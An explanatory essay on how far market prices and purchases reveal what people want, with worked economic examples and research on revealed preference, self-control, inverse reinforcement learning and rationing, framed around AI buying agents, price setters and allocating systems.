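# Market prices as evidence of human preferences for AI systems that steer economies

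## What does a market price say about what people want?

A market price is the amount of money a buyer pays a seller for one unit of a good. Economists have long treated prices as evidence of what people want, because a person who buys something presumably wants it at least as much as anything else the money would have bought. AI systems now shop for people, set prices for firms and help decide who receives scarce resources, and prices are among the most plentiful records of human choice they can learn from. How far these systems should rely on prices depends on what a price measures.

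Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. A commuter caught in the rain who would pay up to $8 for an umbrella buys one at $5 but not at $9. Someone who sees the sale at $5 learns that the commuter was willing to pay at least $5, but can't tell that the limit was $8. A market price forms when many buyers with private limits like this one compete for a limited supply.

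### Five buyers and three units

Suppose five people each want one unit of a good, and their willingness to pay is $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Three units are for sale, and the sellers will take whatever they can get. At a price of $7 only two buyers come forward, a unit sits unsold, and its seller cuts the price. At $3 four buyers compete for three units, and whoever is about to go without offers more. The pushing stops somewhere between $4 and $6, where exactly three people want to buy. Economists call such a resting point a competitive equilibrium: prices at which supply equals demand while no buyer or seller can move the price alone. (With five buyers that last condition is a stretch. Reading each buyer as a thousand people, and each unit as a thousand units, makes it reasonable and changes none of the numbers that matter.)

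If the price settles at $5, an observer who sees three units sell can conclude that three people valued a unit at $5 or more and that the others valued it at $5 or less. The three buyers valued their units at $24 in total and paid $15, but the observer can't infer the remaining $9 of benefit from the price. If the good is a medicine and the first buyer falls gravely ill, that buyer's willingness to pay might rise from $10 to $1,000. The total value would then rise from $24 to $1,014, while the price would stay between $4 and $6.

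The price does track value at the margin, meaning the value of one unit more or one unit less. If one unit is removed, the $6 buyer goes without, a loss of $6, and if one is added, the $4 buyer gets it, a gain of $4. The equilibrium price lies between those two figures, so it is a good guide to the value of small changes in supply but a poor guide to the value of large ones. Destroying all three units would cost the buyers $24, but multiplying price by quantity would give a loss of at most $18.

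In 1776 Adam Smith observed in *Of the Origin and Use of Money* (online at AdamSmithWorks) that nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. This happens because price reflects how much people value one more unit of a good. Water is so plentiful that one more glass adds almost nothing, while diamonds are so scarce that someone will still pay a great deal for one more.

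Sellers' limits also affect the price. *Why do economists like markets?*, a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, describes a market with ten producers, whose costs of making one unit run from 1 to 10, and ten consumers, whose valuations run from 1 to 10. Any price between 5 and 6 clears this market, with five trades. A sixth trade would take a unit that costs 6 to make and give it to someone who values it at 5. If every producer's cost halves, the price falls to between 3.5 and 4 and seven trades take place, although nobody's wants have changed. Price depends on both wants and scarcity, and we can't separate the two from the price alone.

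### Hayek's tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that mixture made prices useful, though it looks like a defect to someone trying to measure wants. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against the idea that a central board could plan production, because the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone by next week. Statistics cannot capture this knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter to a decision. People on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they also need to know something about conditions elsewhere, and Hayek asked how much.

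Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices guide people. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of tin disappears. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, so its users cut back and turn to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer too, their users economize, and the adjustment spreads through the whole economy, though hardly anyone knows the original cause. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer watches a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials. He did not claim that the adjustments are perfect, only that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anybody giving an order.

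Later economists made precise how little traders need to know. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht 2023) illustrates their results with a market of three buyers, who would pay $3, $2 and $1, and three sellers, who would accept $0, $1 and $2. At a price of $1.50, two units are sold, and each trader only has to compare the public price with their own private limit. Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no arrangement that reaches efficient outcomes needs less communication than a competitive market, and Jordan proved in 1982 that every other such arrangement needs more.

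But a price compresses information by leaving some out, and in the tin example it leaves out the cause of the change. As Albrecht puts it, a user of tin doesn't need to know whether demand or supply shifted. An observer who wants to learn about human preferences does. Suppose the price in the five-buyer market rises from $5 to $7. One unit may have been lost, leaving two, so that the price settles between $6 and $8. Or a sixth buyer willing to pay $9 may have arrived, so that the buyers at $10, $9 and $8 take the three units and the price again settles between $6 and $8. The price is the same in both cases, though buyers want more than before only in the second. An AI system that treated every price rise as a sign that people wanted more would therefore be wrong in one of Hayek's two cases. It could do better by also looking at quantities, since two units sell in the first case and three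 in the second.

### What the first welfare theorem proves

Hayek's argument is about information, and whether prices lead people to a good outcome is a separate question. The classical result on that question is the first welfare theorem, which uses a deliberately modest standard, Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no rearrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If a unit in the five-buyer market went to the $4 buyer while the $8 buyer got nothing, the outcome would not be Pareto efficient, because the two could trade at $6 and each gain $2. At the equilibrium price, no such trade remains.

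The theorem extends this from one good to a whole economy. *Welfare Economics* (1987), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives a version in which a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if all individuals and firms are selfish and take prices as given. It credits the proof to Abba Lerner, Oskar Lange and Kenneth Arrow, between 1934 and 1951.

The proof compares the market outcome with a rival outcome that at least one person prefers and nobody likes less. Anyone who prefers the rival did not choose their share of it, so at market prices that share must have cost more than their income. For anyone indifferent between the two, their share of the rival must have cost at least as much as what they bought. Otherwise they could have spent the difference on something slightly better than either. Across everyone, then, the rival costs more than the total of all incomes. That total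 is the value of everything the economy has, namely what people owned at the outset plus firms' profits, and firms have already made those profits as high as market prices allow, so the economy could not have provided the rival.

This result is stronger than it may look, because most ways of arranging an economy are inefficient. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics remarks that if people chose what to consume and produce by throwing darts, their chance of reaching an efficient arrangement would be zero.

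The theorem is also weaker than people often take it to be. One person owning all the world's wealth is Pareto efficient, as the University of Wisconsin notes point out, because any gift to anybody else would leave the owner a little worse off. Equilibrium prices depend on who owned what to begin with, so a different division of property could produce different prices, and by the theorem that outcome would be efficient too. "Better off" in the theorem means only that a person would choose the new bundle of goods over the old one, whether or not the choice does them any good.

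The proof also shows what goes wrong when its assumptions fail. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on outsiders and isn't reflected in the price. The standard example, which the dictionary takes from the economist Arthur Pigou, is a factory whose smoke damages another factory downwind. The upwind owner expands production until the cost of one more unit equals the price, ignoring the damage. The downwind owner would prefer less smoke but can't buy it in any market. So the first step of the proof, that people who prefer an alternative must have found it too expensive, fails. Monopoly invalidates a later step. A firm that can raise the price by holding back output produces less than it profitably could at given prices, so the economy gets less than it could have had.

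### When a price is evidence of want

Reading wants off prices asks for more than efficiency. For the price of a good to be sound evidence of how much people want it, six things need to be at least roughly true:

1. Buyers know their own good and pursue it. In a sales record, a purchase somebody regrets looks the same as a wise one.
2. Money is worth about the same to everyone. If it is not, the buyer who stops at $4 may want the good more than the buyer who offers $6.
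3. Nothing falls on outsiders. If each unit in the five-buyer market did $7 of damage to a neighbor, the third sale would do more harm than good, and the price would still be $5.
4. The seller did not make the want. A price can record demand accurately and still reveal more about the advertising than about the buyers.
5. Nobody controls the price. Otherwise it partly measures the power of whoever sets it.
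6. The chooser is the person who benefits. Parents buy for children, purchasing departments buy for hospital patients, and software has begun to buy for its users.

The theorem requires that trades impose nothing on outsiders and that nobody controls the price. It also requires buyers to pursue whatever they rank highest, but not to know what is good for them. It doesn't address how much money is worth to different people, because Pareto efficiency avoids comparing one person's gain with another's, and it treats wants as fixed without explaining where they came from. Critics have long raised these problems. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics lists among the most common objections that advertising creates preferences and that the real world is full of monopolists, and it calls the neglect of distribution the theorem's most troubling aspect.

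No real market fully satisfies all six conditions. The following sections examine how badly each one fails for particular goods and whether the failure pushes the price above or below what people's wants would justify.

### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can meet prices from different positions, and a flaw in the evidence does different damage in each.

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses or pays for goods on behalf of a person or firm. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact directly. Google began to offer a cautious version in the United States in November 2025. The shopper picks an item, down to size and color, and sets an amount to spend. When the price falls far enough, Google offers to buy the item from the merchant, and pays only after the shopper confirms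 (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). Google's help page adds that the shopper first sees the original price, the new price and the target side by side. A year later, the company had gone further. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Gemini assistant's mode for carrying out tasks had become free in six countries, and that users in the United States could have it pay by card.

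For a buying agent, as for Hayek's user of tin, the market price is mostly a cost. The agent has to judge correctly how much its own user is willing to pay. Shoppers who set a target price on Google come close to stating that amount, which an ordinary shop never asks for, though those hoping for a sale may well name less than their true limit. The agent's purchases then become part of demand, and so part of the evidence that everyone else uses.

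A price setter works for the seller. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that algorithms already drive price setting on digital platforms, and cite German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Delta Air Lines told investors in July 2025 that AI was helping to set about 3 percent of its domestic fares, and that the airline aimed for 20 percent by the end of the year.

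A price setter can learn more about wants than any bystander because it can experiment. At $5, three of the five buyers accept, at $7 two do, and at $9 only one does. With enough trials, it can map the whole range of willingness to pay, including the $24 total, which can't be read from a single market price. It also has a motive to learn this that a neutral observer lacks, since its employer profits from charging the $10 buyer close to $10.

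An allocating system decides who gets which resources, or sets the prices that determine this. No AI system does this for a whole economy, and AI has reopened an old debate about whether a central planner could do it without market prices. Some AI systems have a narrower role. In January 2026, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states. Contractors use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay, and clinicians review refusals. Patients do not bid against one another, so no price ranks their claims, and the system needs another measure of need.

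The gap between price and want matters more for an allocating system than for the other two roles. A buying agent needs to know only one person's limits, and a price setter needs to know only what buyers will pay. An allocating system that handed out the three units itself would need to know how all five claims compare, but a price of $5 only separates the claims above it from those below. To decide whether to keep the factory open, the system would need the $24, or the $1,014.

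## When does a purchase show what the buyer wants?

The $24 of value in the five-buyer market depends on the inference that someone who would pay $10 for a unit wants it at least as much as anything else $10 would buy. The American economist Paul Samuelson gave that inference its modern form in 1938. He started from purchases, whereas earlier economists had started from wants, which nobody can observe, and worked out what people would buy. Revealed preference is what an observer can infer about a person's wants from what they choose when they can afford other options. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that, on this approach, choice comes first and a preference ranking is only a formal way of representing it.

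### Testing purchases for consistency

It takes at least two purchases to show that a shopper's choices don't fit a stable ranking. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $5 on one apple and two pears. The next week the prices have swapped, and the shopper spends $5 on two apples and one pear. In the first week, two apples and one pear would have cost only $4, leaving a dollar for more fruit, so the shopper must have preferred one apple and two pears. But in the second week one apple and two pears would have cost $4, so by the same reasoning the shopper must have preferred two apples and one pear. No stable ranking that places more fruit above less can explain both purchases. Economists call the rule against such reversals the weak axiom of revealed preference.

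Contradictions can also run in a longer circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A, and a test that compares purchases two at a time can miss them. A stronger rule, the generalized axiom, forbids any chain of choices that leads back to its start if, at some step, the rejected bundle cost less than the chosen one. A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that a finite record of purchases obeys this rule exactly when some utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the person likes more) scores every purchase at least as high as anything else the buyer could afford.

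Afriat's theorem also gives a way to find the numbers. For each purchase *i*, the analyst looks for a utility *u*ᵢ and a positive weight *λ*ᵢ, roughly the utility of one more dollar on that occasion. Every pair of purchases has to satisfy

*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ ≤ *λ*ⱼ × (cost of bundle *i* at prices *j* − cost of bundle *j* at prices *j*).

The fruit shopper spent $5 in the second week, when the first bundle would have cost $4, so *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −*λ*₂. The same comparison at first-week prices gives *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −*λ*₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂), which is impossible when both weights are positive.

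A second shopper buys three apples and one pear in the first week and one apple and three pears in the second. Each bundle cost $5 when the shopper bought it and would have cost $7 in the other week. The inequalities become *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ 2*λ*₂ and *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ 2*λ*₁, which have solutions with either bundle ranked higher. This shopper passes the test, but the purchases don't show which bundle the shopper likes better, because the shopper never had the chance to choose between them.

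So passing the test means only that some stable ranking fits the record of purchases. Someone who spends half their fruit money on apples and half on pears, purely from habit, will pass every time. A failure is weak evidence too, since the first shopper may have had a guest in the second week who loved apples. The test also doesn't show whether the ranking has anything to do with the buyer's good, and there are several ways it might not.

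### Ignorance and self-control

The simplest reason a purchase may not show what the buyer wants is ignorance. Suppose two packets of painkillers contain the same drug at the same dose, but a famous brand costs $8 and a store brand costs $3. A buyer who believes the famous brand is stronger may pay the extra $5 every time. They want relief, and they pay the extra because of a false belief about how to get it. An observer could try to separate the desire from the belief by telling the buyer what is in the packets and seeing which one they choose next.

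Information doesn't help buyers who already know they should stop but can't. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much phone use fits this description. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded screen time. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and randomly assigned two treatments.

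The first treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three, which suggests that using these apps now makes people want to use them more later. The second treatment let people set their own daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to use this tool, but 78 percent set limits that constrained them, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

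People were willing to pay that $4.20 to have fewer options, which is a problem for anyone who infers wants from behavior. If they had wanted every minute they spent on the apps, the tool would have been worthless to them. To estimate the total effect, Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model in which lapses strengthen a habit and the habit leads to more use. Under that model, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. The figure depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how fast habits fade. The volunteers did not represent American adults, though reweighting the sample to be more representative made the estimate larger. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that merely offering the tool would have had a smaller effect.

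Individuals also vary widely around the 31 percent average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reported that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They put the resulting loss at about $20.3 billion a year across American users, and compared it with estimates that a single platform benefits its American users by between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year. People can overuse something and still be much better off with it than without it. Treating none of this use as evidence of what people want would be as wrong as treating all of it that way.

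### Why more use need not mean more benefit

Even a company that cares about its users can serve them badly by giving them more of whatever they use most. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it to be kind, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

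Their model splits the user in two. A reflective side gets value *v* from each item it views, gives up *W* (the value of doing something else with the time), and stays interested after each item with probability *q*. An impulsive side reaches for the next item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. When the reflective side is done, the user can leave only once an item fails to trigger the impulse. The user then views, on average,

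1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items,

for an expected net benefit of

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that real interest lasts five items on average, and let the impulse grow stronger:

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

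The company sees the middle column but not the last one. As it makes its content harder to put down, use doubles while the benefit disappears, and then the user abruptly quits. Better content could have produced the same rise in use. With *q* = 0.9 and no impulse, the user also views ten items and gets a net benefit of 10. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the impulse changes, the content that maximizes use always leaves the user with zero benefit.

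In this model, a price could be better evidence than usage because the reflective side decides whether to open the app and foresees what the impulsive side will do. If the company charged for each visit, the user in the third row would pay up to 2, while the user in the fourth row would pay nothing despite viewing more. Real people's foresight is less reliable, but in the phone experiment, people who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 4 percent.

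### Hardship and duty

Revealed preference only compares what a person chose with what else they could have had, so even a well-informed and self-disciplined buyer can mislead an observer if the options were bad. The economist Amartya Sen has described a laborer named Kader Mia, whom thugs knifed in the street when Sen was a child in Bengal. In Sen's account, which the biographical site Lives Retold reproduces, Mia's wife had told him not to enter a hostile area during the riots, but the family had nothing to eat, so he went out to work for very little pay. He died in the hospital. His choice showed that he preferred a dangerous day's work to leaving his family hungry. But anyone who divided his wage by the risk to calculate how much he valued his life would mostly have measured how badly the family needed food.

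Hardship can also change what people want. Sen has argued that people who are deprived for a long time may stop wanting what they can't expect to get, because wanting it would only make them miserable. A girl who grows up where no girl goes to secondary school may never ask to go, and her family may spend nothing on it even after a school opens nearby. Their purchases would still pass Afriat's test. But some people who ask for little haven't adapted in this way and really are content. Observers learn more by offering the option for several years and seeing whether demand grows as people get used to the idea.

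Choices made from duty are harder to classify, because they aren't mistakes. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) describes two prisoners whom the police question separately. Out of loyalty, each refuses to confess, even though confessing would bring a lighter sentence whatever the other did. Someone who inferred their wants from their silence would conclude that they didn't mind the extra time in prison. In a later example from Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing changes when a second apple is added, which looks inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know about manners.

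In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it wrong and act anyway, you act from commitment. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A shopper who pays $3 extra for coffee from a farm that treats its workers well might be acting from either motive, and the sales record would be the same. The $3 is good evidence of what kind of farming the shopper wants to support, but it may be no evidence of how much the coffee improves the shopper's own life.

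People also have wants about their wants. The essay *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes someone who prefers lamb but wishes they liked vegetarian food more, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. Sen proposed representing such wishes with a ranking of preference rankings. He concluded that observing choices could never settle how much commitment matters, and that economists would also need introspection and discussion.

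### Keeping only the choices that can be trusted

Most economists have been reluctant to go that far, because it seems to let the expert decide what is good for people. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to allow for mistakes while still relying on choices. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented.

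Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found in experiments that calling attention to an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of people's Social Security numbers, changed how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $4 for a mug after thinking of a low number and up to $7 after a high one. The shopper always prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug, so Bernheim and Rangel's method keeps both rankings. Between $4 and $7 the shopper's choices conflict, so the method doesn't rank the mug against the money. If the mug sells for $5, the sale therefore doesn't establish that the buyer is better off with it. This range narrows as the irrelevant number has less influence, and in the limit the method gives the same answers as ordinary revealed preference.

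Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings never run in a circle, and that no other rule that always respects the person's choices can rank more pairs of options. But when choices conflict a lot, the method leaves most questions open. To answer more of them, they allow the analyst to drop situations in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of such a mistake might come from a test of what the person knew, from the person's later account, or from brain research.

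Somebody has to decide which situations to drop, and the hard cases are not like the pedestrians. Suppose someone decides in the morning to stay off their phone that night, then picks it up anyway. One view is that the morning choice should count because temptation was far away. Another possibility is that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, so the morning choice was made in ignorance. Bernheim and Rangel concede that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Letting the person choose which choice should count doesn't help, since they would also have to make that decision either before the temptation or during it, which raises the same question.

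The 31 percent figure from the phone experiment therefore depends on a judgment that the experiment can't supply, that the limits people set in advance reflect what they want better than their scrolling does. This judgment is plausible, especially since most people kept their limits for weeks after living with the consequences. Someone who gave both kinds of choice equal weight couldn't say whether people wanted the disputed minutes. Bernheim and Rangel's method usefully requires analysts to name each situation they exclude and defend excluding it, and anyone who disagrees can put the situation back and see what changes. When an AI system learns from purchases, its builders make these decisions, perhaps without noticing.

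### Machines that infer wants

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and tries to work out their reward function, the score they would be trying to maximize. The method is appealing when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down, as with driving. Applied to shopping, it is a more flexible version of what Samuelson proposed.

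To allow for error, many of these programs assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the product of *β* and the option's expected utility, where *β* measures how reliably the person chooses well. At *β* = 0 choices are random, and as *β* grows the person almost always picks the best option. This method works well for occasional slips but badly for habits. If someone resolves every morning to have fruit in the afternoon but eats chips nine days out of ten, a program with *β* = 1 estimates that chips are worth about 2.2 units more to them than fruit (the natural logarithm of 9), and a longer record of the same behavior only reduces the uncertainty in that estimate.

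Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a cleverer program couldn't learn both a person's goals and their errors from behavior alone. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward function into actions, with all the person's skill and biases inside the planner. The program observes only the actions, and for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Buying chips every day fits someone who loves chips and chooses well. It fits equally well someone who wants nothing and acts on reflex, or someone who hates chips and reliably does the opposite of what they want.

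More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the program has complete information about what the person would do in every situation. Afriat's theorem avoids the problem only by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that buyers pick the best bundle they can afford, and under that assumption we can look for a ranking that would explain their purchases.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit the same data, makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any full explanation has to reproduce the person's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behavior. An absurd explanation, such as "this person's goal is to do exactly what they do," adds almost nothing to this minimum. A sensible one adds more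 because it has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. Every explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which flips the sign of both the goals and the planner.

The claim that sensible explanations are complex is less secure than the basic result that behavior fits any goals. The length of a description depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language and offer the claim as a conjecture. The basic result doesn't need that assumption.

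People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions, and that a machine would need some too. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it is too crude. A programmer could instead build in specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue the present, and have the machine estimate their strength along with the person's goals. Or the machine could study how people err on tasks where their goals are known, and assume that they err in similar ways elsewhere. Asking people what they want also helps, but their answers are behavior too, so using them as evidence requires assuming that people mean what they say, at least when they are calm and have no reason to lie.

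Any of these assumptions can be wrong without purchases alone revealing it, but some are safer than others. It is very safe to assume that people don't systematically pursue the opposite of their goals, and that already rules out the most absurd explanations. People disagree about the assumptions that determine whether the morning resolution or the afternoon purchase of chips shows what the buyer wants.

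### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

An AI system might learn a person's ranking of options perfectly and still misunderstand the person. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out too much to represent human values, because people construct them from reasons. Two diners might both rank lentils above lamb, one for the sake of animals and the other on a doctor's advice. If someone invents lamb grown without animals, the first may want it and the second won't. A system that had learned only their rankings couldn't tell the two diners apart.

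Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent what people care about. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and living near an aging parent may have no exchange rate between the two, even after choosing. An observer can calculate the salary the person gave up, but the person never weighed the parent against that figure. Preferences also shift with time and setting, so it is unclear which ones a system with broad responsibilities should satisfy. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on these standards together. They present this as a research program and don't claim that their argument is decisive.

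An assistant who kept ordering chips for someone trying to give them up would be doing the job badly, whatever the purchase history showed. But role standards raise the question that troubled Bernheim and Rangel again, because someone has to decide when an assistant should follow a request and when it should push back. People who disagree about the morning resolution will also disagree about the standard.

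Liberals object to second-guessing purchases on the more basic ground that overriding people's choices is worse than respecting their mistakes. Whoever overrides a choice also makes mistakes, usually knows less about the buyer's circumstances, and doesn't live with the result. Choosing also matters in its own right. Sen, in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, imagines Natasha, who has thought it over and decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in, they plainly violate her freedom. If they order her to go out, they still take the decision away from her, even though she ends up where she wanted to be. A machine that identified her wants perfectly and acted on them without asking would do her the same wrong. Bernheim and Rangel allow for a similar view, on which choices deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

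This objection is strong against forbidding a purchase or replacing it with another. It is much weaker against the limit tool in the phone experiment, which changed behavior only for people who chose to use it. It also has little bearing on how to interpret a purchase. A buying agent can order the chips, because its user is entitled to them, without concluding that it should suggest a bigger bag next week. An allocating system can less easily separate carrying out a choice from interpreting it, because it has to fund some things and not others, and what it funds determines what people can choose next.

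## How far does willingness to pay measure need rather than wealth?

Even when a purchase reflects exactly what a buyer wants, it may be poor evidence that the buyer wants the good more than someone else does. In the five-buyer market, the buyer who would pay at most $6 got a unit, and the buyer who would pay at most $4 did not. The first buyer may have had more use for it, or may just have had more money.

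### What a bid leaves out

Buying anything means giving up whatever else the money would have bought. How much that matters depends on the marginal utility of money, which is how much one more dollar improves a person's life. Economists often write it as *λ*. If a good would improve the buyer's life by *u*, and each dollar spent on it makes the rest of that life worse by *λ*, the buyer will pay up to the point where the two balance. Willingness to pay is therefore approximately

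*w* ≈ *u* / *λ*.

A high bid can come from a large *u*, the benefit a buyer gets from the good, or a small *λ*, the benefit the buyer gets from an extra dollar. Rich people usually have a smaller *λ* because their last dollar buys something they would hardly miss, while a poor household's last dollar may buy groceries. Suppose one buyer bids $6 and has a *λ* of 1, while another bids $4 and has a *λ* of 3. The benefit of the unit is then 6 for the first buyer and 12 for the second, but the market gives it to the first.

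The formula is only approximate because *λ* rises as a buyer's money runs out, which matters little for an umbrella but a lot for surgery. Suppose two patients need an operation that would add 1 to either patient's utility, and that a person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, so that each doubling of income helps everyone equally. A patient with $20,000 would pay at most about $12,600 for the operation, while a patient with $200,000 would pay up to about $126,000, ten times as much for the same benefit.

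No record of purchases can reveal *λ*, because multiplying both a person's *u* for every good and their *λ* by ten leaves all their bids unchanged. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that economists have no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and many later economists stopped trying. But adding up bids still involves that comparison. Anyone who concludes from bids of $6 and $4 that the first buyer needs the unit more has assumed that *λ* is the same for both, which is very implausible when one is rich and the other poor.

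This problem matters for a system that allocates goods among people, because it has to compare people whose *λ* can differ. A buying agent with a single user can mostly ignore it, since roughly the same *λ* applies to everything the user buys in a given month.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and rations

Prices respond to need, but they may also favor the rich. A government could avoid this by giving everyone the same amount, though equal rations ignore differences in need. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), worked out when each method is better at matching a scarce good with need.

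In this model, each person chooses a quantity *x* to maximize the benefit of the good minus the value of the money spent on it, *λpx*, where *p* is the price. With a benefit that levels off in a simple way (a quadratic function), the person buys

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*.

Here *ε* is the person's need for the good compared with the average, *A* sets the general level of demand, and *B* measures how strongly people respond to cost. Weitzman multiplies the price by *λ* because $3 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. He scales the numbers so that *ε* averages 0 and *λ* averages 1, and assumes need and income are unrelated.

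Suppose there are *x̄* units per person. Average demand is *A* − *Bp*, so the market clears when *A* − *Bp* = *x̄*. Weitzman's ideal is the allocation the market would produce if everybody had the same income. Setting *λ* to 1 for everyone gives each person *x̄* + *ε*, the average plus or minus an adjustment for need.

Equal rations give everyone *x̄*, so each person's amount is wrong by *ε*. Weitzman measures the loss by squaring the errors and averaging them, which gives the variance of need, V[*ε*]. With prices, a person actually buys *x̄* + *ε* − *Bp*(*λ* − 1). The need term is right, but the last term gives too much to people with a low *λ* and too little to people with a high one. The average squared error is *B*²*p*²V[*λ*]. Subtracting the loss under prices from the loss under rations gives the advantage of prices:

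*δ* = V[*ε*] − *B*²*p*²V[*λ*].

Prices do better when needs differ a lot, and rations do better when the value of a dollar differs a lot.

For example, suppose *A* = 13, *B* = 1 and *p* = 3, so there are 10 units per person. Half the people have high need (*ε* = 2) and half have low need (*ε* = −2), so V[*ε*] = 4. In a fairly equal society, *λ* is 0.5 for the rich half and 1.5 for the poor half, so V[*λ*] = 0.25. In a more unequal one, *λ* is 0.2 for the rich half and 1.8 for the poor half, so V[*λ*] = 0.64.

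| Person | Ideal | Equal rations | Prices, fairly equal society | Prices, unequal society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 12 | 10 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Rich, low need | 8 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Poor, high need | 12 | 10 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Poor, low need | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Prices do better than rations in the fairly equal society, where *δ* = 4 − 9 × 0.25 = 1.75, but worse in the unequal one, where *δ* = 4 − 9 × 0.64 = −1.76. The table shows that poor people with high need still get more than rich people with low need in the fairly equal society, but get less in the unequal one. With these four types of people, the market loses its advantage exactly where that order reverses.

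Scarcity also weakens the case for the market. If supply in the fairly equal society falls from 10 units per person to 9, the price rises by a third to 4 and *δ* falls to 4 − 16 × 0.25 = 0. The shortage eliminates the market's advantage even though nobody's needs or income have changed. Price is therefore the least reliable guide to need in an emergency shortage, when a government most wants to know who is in need.

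The formula contains *λ*, which nobody can observe, but Weitzman also rewrote it in terms of measurable quantities. *δ* equals twice the variance of demand among people with the same income, minus the variance of demand in the whole population. In the fairly equal society, that is 8 − 6.25 = 1.75, as before. So prices do better if more than half the variance in demand is among people with the same income. An AI system with purchase records and customers' incomes could run this test on thousands of goods.

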